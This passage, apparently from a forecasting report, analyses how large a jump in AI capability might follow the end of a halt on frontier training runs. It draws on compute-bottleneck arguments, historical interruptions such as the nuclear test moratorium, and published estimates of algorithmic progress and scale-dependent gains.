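They do not show the calculation, but the formulas above can reproduce it. At a σ of 0.7, unlimited labour raises research input about fivefold. With β at 1 and no duplicated work, software then improves at a rate of 5g/S. Progress falls back to its speed before the agents arrived once S reaches 5, so the acceleration ends within one order of magnitude. With β at 0.5, it ends when S reaches 25, which is more than one order of magnitude, so the claim depends on β as well as σ.

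S keeps rising after that point, but more slowly. On these assumptions, it would reach about 20 after three years with β at 1, or about 110 with β at 0.5. If compute had kept growing, the old trend would have brought S to 43. An unlimited supply of agents might therefore do little more than make up for the lost growth in compute.

Epoch AI also points out that software libraries and AI coding tools had automated much of the programming in research by 2025 without dramatically accelerating science. It concedes in the essay that all this evidence is weak, and considers a software-only acceleration unlikely but not impossible. In Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil repeats the objection and adds that a shortage of real-world data is another bottleneck.

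Cunningham and colleagues provide a more recent test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would accelerate without any growth in compute or staff if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents is 9%. At that level, φ is below zero, even if developers can retrain their agents. But the gain has been rising lately, and they do not rule out that it will soon reach 15%.

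### The reply, and which parts hold under a limit on run size

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson answers the sceptics, first by questioning their use of elasticities from other industries. The ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold in the underlying data, but the sceptics extrapolate over many orders of magnitude. The elasticities also measure only the effect of having more workers, whereas agents would become smarter and faster too. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whatever they have plenty of. Fast-thinking agents might reorganise AI research in days or weeks.

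Davidson also finds the ceilings implied by the usual estimates of σ, from about 0.45 to 0.87, hard to believe. At those values, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress by a factor of at most 2 to 100, depending on σ. He thinks a maximum below 10 is implausible and doubts even one below 30, which would put σ between about 0.83 and 1. He bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers, and accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low maximum.

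Within that range, Forethought expects a lack of compute to make little difference until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. In the table above, a thousandfold increase in labour already gives three times as much research input at a σ of 1 as at 0.83, which suggests that compute starts to matter somewhat earlier.

The rest of the reply concerns how AI research works, and a legal limit affects each part differently.

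Davidson argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, and may also be able to run twice as many agents. If both inputs double, R also doubles, whatever the value of σ, and the ceiling on research rises with S.

Much of this would still hold during a halt, because the limit applies to physical compute. If the ceiling were a hundredth of the compute used to train the old frontier model, an S of 100 would let researchers legally experiment on models as capable as that one, unless regulators had lowered the ceiling. Under a ban on all training, the argument would apply only to experiments on running existing models.

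But better algorithms do not narrow the gap in scale between researchers' experiments and the run they are preparing for, because they increase the effective compute of both by the same factor. If the first run after resumption uses five times the compute of the old frontier run, the largest test allowed under the ceiling will be 500 times smaller than that first run, however large S becomes.

Davidson anticipates a similar objection, that progress requires experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. He replies that the world can run far fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed by now.

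This is good evidence about ordinary conditions, but weaker evidence about a halt. Throughout those ten years, developers kept training frontier models, and each one was also a full-size test of the methods behind it. A low ceiling would end these tests, and the historical record contains no comparable period.

Agents could also choose and run experiments better by thinking harder about which ideas to test, catching bugs before a run starts and stopping failing runs early. All of this would remain legal wherever small experiments remain legal. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that in some situations AI systems are already more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work.

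Other evidence suggests that agents are not yet good at designing experiments. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, much more powerful chips for a set of research projects. An automated reviewer's quality score for the agent's papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The study concludes that poor experiment design held the agent back, rather than a lack of compute. This counts against the sceptics, at least for small projects, but the agent also fell short at something Davidson expects agents to contribute.

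The last part of the reply is that small tests can stand in for large ones, and under a low ceiling research would depend almost entirely on this. Whitfill and Wu represent the effect with a multiplier, x. If results from runs a thousand times smaller than the frontier carry over reliably, x is 1,000, and a budget that covers one frontier experiment covers a thousand small ones that are just as informative. A constant x does not change whether progress accelerates. For x to affect that, agents would have to keep finding ways to extrapolate from ever smaller runs.

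Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs. But other improvements depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse and large models better. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson finds that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Agents limited to small runs would tend to keep what works in small models and discard some of the ideas that would matter most in large ones.

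Ho and Whitfill suggest measuring the compute bottleneck directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their discoveries. They add that testing whether a discovery works at the frontier takes a frontier-scale run, so these tests would have to happen before a halt.

When training resumes, a developer could therefore have a long list of promising changes that no one had tried at full size. Some would probably fail in a large run or interfere with one another, so a careful developer would introduce them a few at a time. Part of the progress from the halt would then appear in the second or third large model. The jump to the first would be smaller, but the models after it would improve unusually fast.

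Davidson estimated a 10 to 40% chance that better software would raise effective compute by at least five orders of magnitude within a year on existing hardware. That estimate was for developers who could run experiments of any size their chips allowed. It would probably change little if training runs were capped at the size of the old frontier. If the cap were a hundred times lower, the chance should be smaller, by an amount that depends mainly on how well small tests predict large runs. If all training were banned, it is hard to see how agents could find and confirm improvements that large.

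## The case for gradual catching up: what other technologies did after interruptions

War, regulation and technical obstacles have interrupted work on many technologies. When work resumed, few jumped to the level they would have reached without the interruption. If AI followed the same pattern, the jump after a halt would be modest, and progress would then look much like it did before the halt.

### Two models of resumption

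AI Impacts sets out two simple models. In the catch-up model, progress has an underlying curve that developers return to as soon as the rules let them. In the delay model, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so AI stays permanently behind by the length of the halt.

The table quantifies both using Forethought's estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. It assumes a three-year halt during which the old frontier model remains the best available, and sets that model's effective compute to 1.

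| | No halt | Catch-up model | Delay model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day before resumption | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| First full-size run, soon after resumption | 1,000 | 1,000 | Slightly above 1 |
| One year after resumption | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Three years after resumption | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

A developer that recovers a fraction f of the lost progress gets a jump of 10^(3f), or about 32 if it recovers half.

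AI Impacts expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two models but doesn't estimate where. Besides the practice that teams gain from intermediate runs, one reason to doubt full catch-up is that better models bring in revenue, investment, skilled staff and useful data, which all help produce the next model. A halt would interrupt only part of this cycle, because existing models could still earn money and do research.

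AI Impacts also suggests asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with an equally large training run. If it would have been much weaker, then building GPT-4 required the algorithms and experience developers gained in the intervening years, as well as enough chips. During a halt, agents could supply many of the algorithms, but they could not supply the experience that comes from doing progressively larger runs.

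### A search for overhang in other industries

Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical cases of catch-up in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies*. He examined several hundred graphs from 21 case studies of technological progress and the 135 entries in the Performance Curve Database. Most of the database entries give a technology's average cost and production over time.

He looked for technologies that had improved along a steady trend, paused, and then grown rapidly back to the old trend. The pause had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a regulation, because a field that stalls on a hard technical problem is a poor guide to what happens after a ban. The later growth also had to come from better inputs, such as stronger engines for vehicles or faster chips for AI. Separately, he looked for technologies that governments had banned and then fully legalised.

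Only the land speed record came close. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. Engines kept improving in the meantime as the armed forces developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds rose very quickly for two years, then stopped rising just short of the old trend. Few people were spending much money on the record, and Heninger suspects that in a more important field someone would have tried a jet engine sooner, which would have made progress smoother.

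Optical cables fit the expected pattern better, because their performance stalled in the 1980s and then climbed rapidly back to trend. Heninger excludes them because the next generation of cable needed three design changes to work together, so the delay came from the technology itself. That is a good reason not to count them as a precedent for a ban, but they show that a technology can return quickly to its old trend once several missing advances are in place.

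American Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, is the clearest case of a ban that a government later reversed. Industrial methods improved during the ban, and other countries kept making alcohol. Heninger could find no comparable production costs from before and after. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which is weak evidence that alcohol had not suddenly become much cheaper, since drinking depends on many things besides cost.

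Heninger's last comparison is with nuclear power, which was getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of nuclear power hope that looser rules would cut construction costs tenfold, back to their 1960s level. Nobody expects the millionfold reduction that the old trend would imply today. But this is evidence only of what people expect, and the cost of materials alone rules out anything like a millionfold reduction.

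Pauses are common. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) finds 18 plateaus in eleven series of performance data, lasting 21 years on average. But many of these had technical or economic causes, and Heninger does not count how many of the pauses in his own data were imposed from outside. Land speed might therefore be one partial rebound out of three such pauses or out of thirty. His study shows that large rebounds are rare in the history of technology, but it provides much less evidence on how often they follow a ban.

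### Why rebounds might be rare

Heninger offers several explanations, which apply to a training halt to different degrees.

Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences imposed a temporary ban on experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Strict guidelines replaced it after a conference at Asilomar the following year, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the ban. Similar rules for AI would shrink the jump by limiting the size of the first training run, though the algorithms developed during the halt would still be available.

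A ban can also drive away investors and skilled people. Investors might return quickly, but people who have changed careers are harder to get back. Losing researchers matters less if agents do most of the research, because developers can keep running agents for as long as they have the chips. Losing the engineers who know how to manage a very large training run would still matter.

A ban may also slow improvement in a technology's inputs by removing one of their main customers. Jet engines didn't depend on demand from racing drivers, but AI developers are major buyers of advanced chips. Inference that remains legal would sustain some of that demand. This argument applies to the hardware stored up during a halt, but not to the algorithms.

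He concludes that a rebound is plausible enough to worry about but should not be the default forecast. He thinks AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace after a temporary ban.

### Warships after the naval treaties

Critics of Heninger's study proposed the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as a counterexample. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted battleships, and the treaty limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Over the same period, aircraft advanced from biplanes to much faster monoplanes that could operate from carriers. The United States built carriers rapidly once it entered the Second World War, and one critic estimated that American carrier strength had grown about eightfold by 1945.

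Heninger replied that the available figures for total naval tonnage seem to show a rebound for the United States, and perhaps for Italy, but not for the other great powers. The figures are very poor, because they mix warships with support vessels and active ships with reserves, and in places they appear to be wrong by a factor of ten. A naval historian in the same discussion said that a war with Japan would have produced a large carrier fleet with or without the treaties.

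That last objection seems decisive for tonnage. Tonnage mostly measures how much a country spends on its navy, and wartime spending would have risen anyway. A fair test would compare the quality of ships of equal size before and after the limits, and neither side offered one. The aircraft are still suggestive, because they improved outside the treaty's limits on ships and changed what the ships built afterwards could do.

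### The nuclear test moratorium

A closer parallel is the period from 1958 to 1961, when the United States and the Soviet Union stopped exploding nuclear weapons but kept designing them. Ogle (1985), in *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*, describes the American side from official papers and interviews with more than 70 participants. Ogle helped direct American tests before and after the moratorium.

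American laboratories could still calculate and design, and in 1959 Livermore introduced the idea behind what newspapers later called the neutron bomb. Their ability to test declined much faster. Los Alamos planned to move about a tenth of its testing staff to other work within a year, and Ogle judged that the Pacific proving ground at Eniwetok went from active use to being nearly useless in about a year and a half.

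The two countries resumed testing at very different speeds. The Soviet Union, which had apparently prepared in advance, carried out 45 tests in 65 days from 1 September 1961. The United States carried out its first underground test two weeks after the Soviet restart, partly because related projects had kept key staff together. It had no such projects for atmospheric testing, and its atmospheric tests did not begin until the following April. One high-altitude test succeeded only on the fourth attempt, after a missile in an earlier attempt had burned on the launch pad and contaminated the pad with plutonium.

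The stored designs did better than the test organisation. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Dominic* reports that 29 of the 36 tests in the 1962 American series evaluated advanced designs that the laboratories had worked on before and during the moratorium. The colleagues who completed Ogle's book after his death report that most, and perhaps all, of the weapons tested at Christmas Island in that series performed admirably. This is hard to reconcile with a pure delay model, in which the laboratories would have restarted from their 1958 designs.

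During the moratorium, the laboratories certified some weapons without testing them because they trusted their theories and computer programs. Robert Thorn, deputy director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1985 that when these weapons were finally tested, some worked and others did not. The same colleagues believe that if the moratorium had continued, a large part of the American stockpile would have been in serious trouble by the mid-1960s. They were arguing for continued testing, so they had a reason to stress the failures, but they also acknowledge the successes of 1962.

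Some forecasts made during the moratorium were also too optimistic. In 1960, officials asked the laboratories what a few more years of testing might achieve. The highest estimates for large weapons, which Ogle attributes to Livermore's Edward Teller, depended on a breakthrough that still had not happened some twenty years later.

The size of the jump can't be estimated from the moratorium, because much of the data on weapon performance is secret and nobody has compared the designs of 1962 with what uninterrupted testing would have produced. Agents under a low ceiling on training would also have an advantage over the weapons scientists, because they could test their ideas on small models, while a weapons laboratory could not explode a small bomb to check its plans for a large one. Still, the experience favours an intermediate model, in which many stored ideas work the first time and others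 have faults that appear only in full-scale use.

### When research continues during the interruption

Many of the pauses in the historical data stopped research as well as production. AI Impacts notes that several plateaus fell during the Second World War, when research priorities changed sharply. A field whose research stopped has little unused progress to apply when the pause ends. But people kept improving jet engines and warhead designs during interruptions, and they put those improvements to use soon afterwards. Two cases are far too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that Heninger's mostly negative result is a poor guide to the effect of algorithms developed during a halt.

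Research by agents might go faster than research did before the halt, a possibility that neither of AI Impacts' models covers. Suppose agents start out improving software at eight times the old speed but never improve themselves. By the calculation used earlier for frozen agents, S would reach about 220 after three years, compared with about 32 at the old pace. If developers then used the same amount of hardware as before, they would recover about 80% of the total progress lost (f = 0.8). If their hardware had also kept growing at its old rate, f would be about 1.3, and the first large model would be ahead of where AI would have been without a halt. If, as the sceptics assume, experiment compute stayed fixed and agents gave no useful help, S would reach only 5 to 8, and f would be 0.2 to 0.3 with the old amount of hardware. We cannot use history to choose between these figures, because no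 earlier industry had a research workforce that it could copy.

A halt would also change what researchers look for. When training runs grow every year, a new technique is worth adopting only if it keeps working in larger runs. Under a fixed limit, developers compete to build the best model of legal size, so a technique no longer has to work in larger runs. The easiest remaining improvements might then be ones that do little for a large run.

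A fixed limit on compute could also help by giving developers a reason to gamble on drastically more efficient methods. They have little reason to do so when they expect far more compute next year. Some of these methods might work even better in large training runs, though AI Impacts doubts that developers have left many such methods unexplored.

The balance probably depends on when developers expect the halt to end. If they knew the date, they would have good reason to choose methods suited to a large run, much as the Soviet Union seems to have prepared its tests before the moratorium ended. If the halt looked permanent, they would have more reason to tailor their algorithms to the legal limit, and they would have fewer methods ready for a large run if training resumed unexpectedly.

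## How fast algorithms improve, and how much of that depends on larger training runs

Any estimate of the jump depends on how fast software efficiency was growing before the halt. If S kept tripling every year, it would reach 27 after three years, compared with 1,000 if it kept growing tenfold. Published estimates are even further apart, and Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. Part of the spread comes from researchers holding different things fixed when they measure progress. Some of the growth they measure may depend on training runs getting larger, and that part would stop during a halt.

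### From 3 times a year to 60

Ho and colleagues made the best-known early estimate in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, they compared how accurately 231 language models predicted text, and fitted an equation relating this accuracy to each model's size, training data and date. From this they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy fell by a factor of about three each year, halving about every eight months. The 95% interval, recalculated with newer data, runs from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 64 a year.

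The study's equation assumes that all developers had equally good software on any given date. But developers with more compute probably also had better methods, and a statistical analysis can easily confuse the effects of the two. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by the study's first author, says that correcting for this might make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

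Other sources give similar central figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about 3× based on the falling price of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because a guess, a price trend and a prediction score don't measure the same quantity.

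Most estimates from 2025 onwards are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaced prediction accuracy with a capability score built from 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It then used the equation

C = k · log F + b

where C is the capability score, F is training compute, k is the effect of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, the study used three families of Llama models, since Meta had trained several sizes in each family with the same methods. Once k is known, b can be calculated for any model with a known training compute. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168) each year, or about 6.

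Small errors in k change the estimate greatly, because k is inside an exponential. The Llama 2 family alone gives an estimate of 4x a year, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20x. Across all three families, the intervals range from 1x to 50x a year.

The same equation suggests that, with training compute held fixed, better software alone would raise the capability score by about 0.3 a year. The leading models' score rose by 0.55 a year, but their training compute was also growing. Capping training compute at the old frontier would therefore preserve a little over half the recent pace, provided software kept improving as fast as before.

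The top of Barnett's range comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in December 2025. It groups models into bands of similar capability and tracks how quickly the compute needed to reach each band falls. In the median band, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. The overall forecast for the following year is a factor of 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, so the 60 in the title is well above the central estimate.

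Each band contains only a few models, so one release can change the result enormously. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that this pair implies a 5¹²-fold improvement per year, or more than 200 million-fold. Developers can also train models specifically to do well on benchmarks. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found rates of 16× to 26× per year plausible for the cost of reaching a benchmark score, but thought they overstated real algorithmic progress.

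Epoch AI's 2026 review puts progress at about 10 times a year. This figure includes post-training, the stage in which developers take a model that has learned to predict text and teach it to reason, follow instructions and use tools. Most of the other studies capture this stage poorly, because few developers disclose how much compute they spend on it. The review cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. One case in the review suggests slower progress, of 2 to 5 times a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

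| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Accuracy in predicting text | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | 6 times | 1 to 50 (across three model families) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Band of capability scores | 20 times | 2 to 200 (80% interval) |
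| Epoch AI, 2026 | Capability, including post-training | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

For finished models, a tenfold improvement in algorithms per year seems a reasonable central estimate, and threefold a reasonable low one. But neither figure measures how much algorithmic progress would accumulate during a halt.

### Copying old models and cleaning up data

The MIRI estimate is for catch-up progress, which lets developers reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Some methods contribute a lot to catch-up progress but little to frontier progress, which the jump depends on.

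Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is the clearest example. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. But distillation requires a stronger model to copy. Under a low ceiling, developers could distil the old frontier model into ever smaller legal models, and S would appear to rise quickly. The first full-size run after resumption would probably gain little from this, because no stronger model would exist.

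Better data also accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published training methods and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and six years of better methods reduced it 3.7-fold. These gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total of about 44-fold, or 1.9 times a year. That is well below the estimates in the table, perhaps because the runs were tiny, the methods were all public and the experiment left out post-training.

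Research agents could do a lot of this work during a halt. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could test data improvements by training on different collections and comparing the results. However, some improvements that agents find in small experiments might help less in the larger runs after the halt. A small model benefits from carefully chosen text because it can absorb only a limited amount, but a large model can make use of almost any text. Strict filtering would leave the large model with too little text, so it would have to train on the same text many times.

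### OpenAI's graph of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models, a rare internal record of progress at a leading developer (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits based partly on this measure. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Researchers calculate the loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.69 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of one half.

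*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on OpenAI code kept out of their training data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of the losses: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

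OpenAI's pretraining evidently improved much faster in 2026, but the graph plots loss against date, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs. Raschka would like to see the same models plotted against training compute. The training data might also have changed. The test material is code, so adding more code to the training data would probably lower the loss even with the same algorithms.

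The improvement is also hard to convert into effective compute. Loss has a floor because some of any text is unpredictable, and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists an unknown floor among the drawbacks that Pachocki acknowledges. Suppose that each tenfold increase in effective compute closes about a fifth of the remaining gap to the floor. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would then represent a 6-fold increase if the floor were zero, 17-fold if it were 0.3 and 95-fold if it were 0.5.

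The sharp bend in the graph may come partly from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the figures might not correct for a new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could hide real progress in the earlier years. Toby Ord also suspects an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little test data.

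The explanation most relevant to a halt comes from *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous forum user. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its research continued and its stock of chips grew. Around March 2026 it solved the problem, put two years of accumulated research into a new model and then used the spare compute for several larger runs. The acceleration would then be the release of an overhang at a single company, after a technical failure instead of a ban. gw treats this as the leading explanation without claiming that it is definitely true. If it is right, research accumulated over a two-year interruption can take effect within months. But OpenAI had no legal limit on its experiments during those years, so agents working under a low limit might make less progress in the same time.

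Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 had little advantage over GPT-4 on the graph, though almost three years separated them. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3. The two models had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127, mostly because of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it practise tasks and rewarding success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and makes the same point about reinforcement learning.

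As a result, loss and capability indices accelerated at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its capability index to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was barely moving. In 2026, the loss broke from its trend but capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use a longer output.

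The size of the jump depends a good deal on how the law treats post-training. If the law counts only the compute in each new run, developers could keep training the old frontier model with reinforcement learning, in runs small enough to be legal. The best existing model would then improve during the halt, so the jump at the end would be smaller.

### Improvements that grow with the size of the run

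Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the individual inventions behind the efficiency gains since 2012. They first ran ablation experiments on a small modern transformer, replacing one component at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model needed. The components included the optimiser, which adjusts the model's numbers during training, and the method of representing each word's position in a sentence. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

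The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, along with the gain from replacing the older LSTM design, would give a 21.7-fold improvement, but the full combination achieved only 7.9-fold. Even after adding published estimates for changes they did not test, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, whereas the trend Ho and colleagues found implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

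They then looked for gains that grow with scale, by training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitting a curve to each design:

L − E = A · C^(−α)

Here L is loss, E is its floor, C is training compute, and A and α are constants. A higher α means loss falls faster as compute grows. α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage widens as compute grows. Reversing the main changes made to transformers since 2017 lowered α only to 0.089.

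Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for training runs in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. This is the product of three factors: 352 from moving from LSTMs to early transformers, 3.7 from a better balance between model size and data, and 2.6 from everything else. The first two factors both grow with compute, and together they make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

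Influential advice from 2020 was to spend most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. Researchers had extrapolated this from small models, and later work found that the small sizes were part of the reason they got it wrong. That makes the mistake relevant to a halt. In 2022 the Chinchilla study recommended increasing model size and data equally. By the formula Gundlach and colleagues derive, this correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but 3.4 at 10²² and about 130 at 10²⁶.

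Their extrapolation is uncertain, partly because the experiments stopped below about 10¹⁸ FLOP, at least four orders of magnitude short of the 2023 runs. An error of up to 25% in the measured difference between the two values of α could put the total gain anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. An earlier version of the paper, which Epoch AI discusses, put the gain at more than 20,000-fold for runs of 10²³ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

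Epoch AI finds the argument for scale dependence persuasive but incomplete, because the experiments did not test better data or post-training. It also notes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than larger runs do.

The switch from LSTMs to transformers, which began in 2017, accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. That switch cannot explain the estimate of 6 times a year from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which uses Llama models, already transformers, as its reference. The gains from more recent changes such as reinforcement learning may also grow with scale, but the experiments cover nothing after 2023. There is therefore strong evidence that some major improvements depend on scale, but much weaker evidence that most current progress does.

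### What a small experiment would miss

We can use the fitted values of α to estimate how much an improvement's advantage would grow between an experiment allowed during a halt and the first run after it. If the ratio of the new design's exponent to the existing one's is the same as the transformer's to the LSTM's, each tenfold increase in the size of the run multiplies the advantage by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4. If the exponents differ only as much as those of new and old transformers, which are much closer, the multiplier is about 1.1.

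The table assumes that each change reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 at the legal ceiling. As in the earlier example, the ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the old frontier, and the first run after resumption uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Change like the switch to transformers | Change like later transformer improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 10²², a small experiment | 0.25 | 1.2 |
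| 10²⁴, the largest legal run | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10²⁶, the old frontier | 9 | 1.8 |
| 5 × 10²⁶, the first run after resumption | 17 | 2 |

In the middle column, a change that saves a factor of 1.5 at the ceiling saves a factor of 17 after training resumes. If agents had raised S to 20, measured in the largest legal runs, and that figure included this one change, S in the full-size run would be about 220 and the jump would be about 1,100 instead of 100.

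But agents might discard such a change, because its value in the small experiment is 0.25, meaning the new design needs four times as much compute as the old one. Patel and Han describe another kind of improvement that small tests miss. Much of the research on model design has gone into making large runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. These problems might not arise in small runs, so agents would have nothing to fix until large runs resume. Epoch AI adds that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, though it became very valuable for later models.

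Agents could do better by testing each promising idea at several sizes and comparing the slopes. Gundlach and colleagues did this for the transformer with very little compute, running their final experiments in three days on eight older Nvidia chips. But they knew which design to test, whereas agents would have to run the comparison on a long list of candidates, most of them useless. Slopes fitted to small models can also mislead, as they did when they produced the mistaken advice of 2020.

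Large discoveries of this kind have been rare. Gundlach and colleagues identify two between 2012 and 2023, so a three-year halt at the old pace of research would produce about half a discovery on average. The scale-dependent part of the jump could therefore differ greatly from what the past decade's average suggests. It might well be close to nothing, or it might be a factor of ten from a single invention.

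### Correcting past rates for a halt

The rates in the first table come from years in which developers hired more researchers, bought more compute for experiments and trained larger models. A halt ends the growth in the size of training runs and may slow the growth in researchers and experiment compute.

Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1 times a year in the compute used for notable models. This growth increased the benefit of existing inventions. By their estimates, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from about 77-fold at 2017 run sizes to at least 352-fold at 2023 run sizes. Their estimated total algorithmic gain of 3,360-fold works out to 2.1 times a year. Measured against LSTMs, larger runs alone could account for about 1.6 times a year, which leaves only about 1.3 times a year for new discoveries.

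That correction is too large for the recent estimates, which compare transformers with other transformers. These estimates still need some correction if newer methods also benefit from scale, but nobody has measured how much.

The growth in research inputs calls for a second correction. By the rule used earlier, g settles at λn/β while research input grows at a steady rate n. If research input stops growing when the halt begins, then after t years

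ln S = g · t · [ln(1 + λnt) / (λnt)]

The term in square brackets is the share of the old progress that remains, in orders of magnitude. It does not depend on how fast S was growing. If λ is 0.6, Forethought's median, and research input used to grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, roughly the past growth in experiment compute, the share is 75% for a one-year halt and 52% for a three-year halt.

| Yearly growth in S before the halt | S after three years at the old pace | S after three years with research inputs frozen |
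|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 | 6 |
| 6 times | 216 | 17 |
| 10 times | 1,000 | 37 |
| 60 times | 216,000 | 620 |

The correction narrows the range of outcomes considerably, but the choice of starting rate still changes the result by a factor of 100. The share for three years would be about 60% if staff and experiment compute mattered equally and staff had grown by 1.6 times a year, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. The share would be higher if developers kept adding chips for experiments during the halt. But if growing run sizes produced a third of the orders of magnitude in the 10-times rate, S would reach only about 11 after three years instead of 37.

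The same issues affect φ. Epoch AI argues that if software has been improving by 10 times a year instead of 3, earlier studies underestimated r, the returns to research, perhaps several-fold. Estimates of r would fall again if some of those gains came from larger training runs. On balance, Epoch AI thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than the review's author previously believed. It gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

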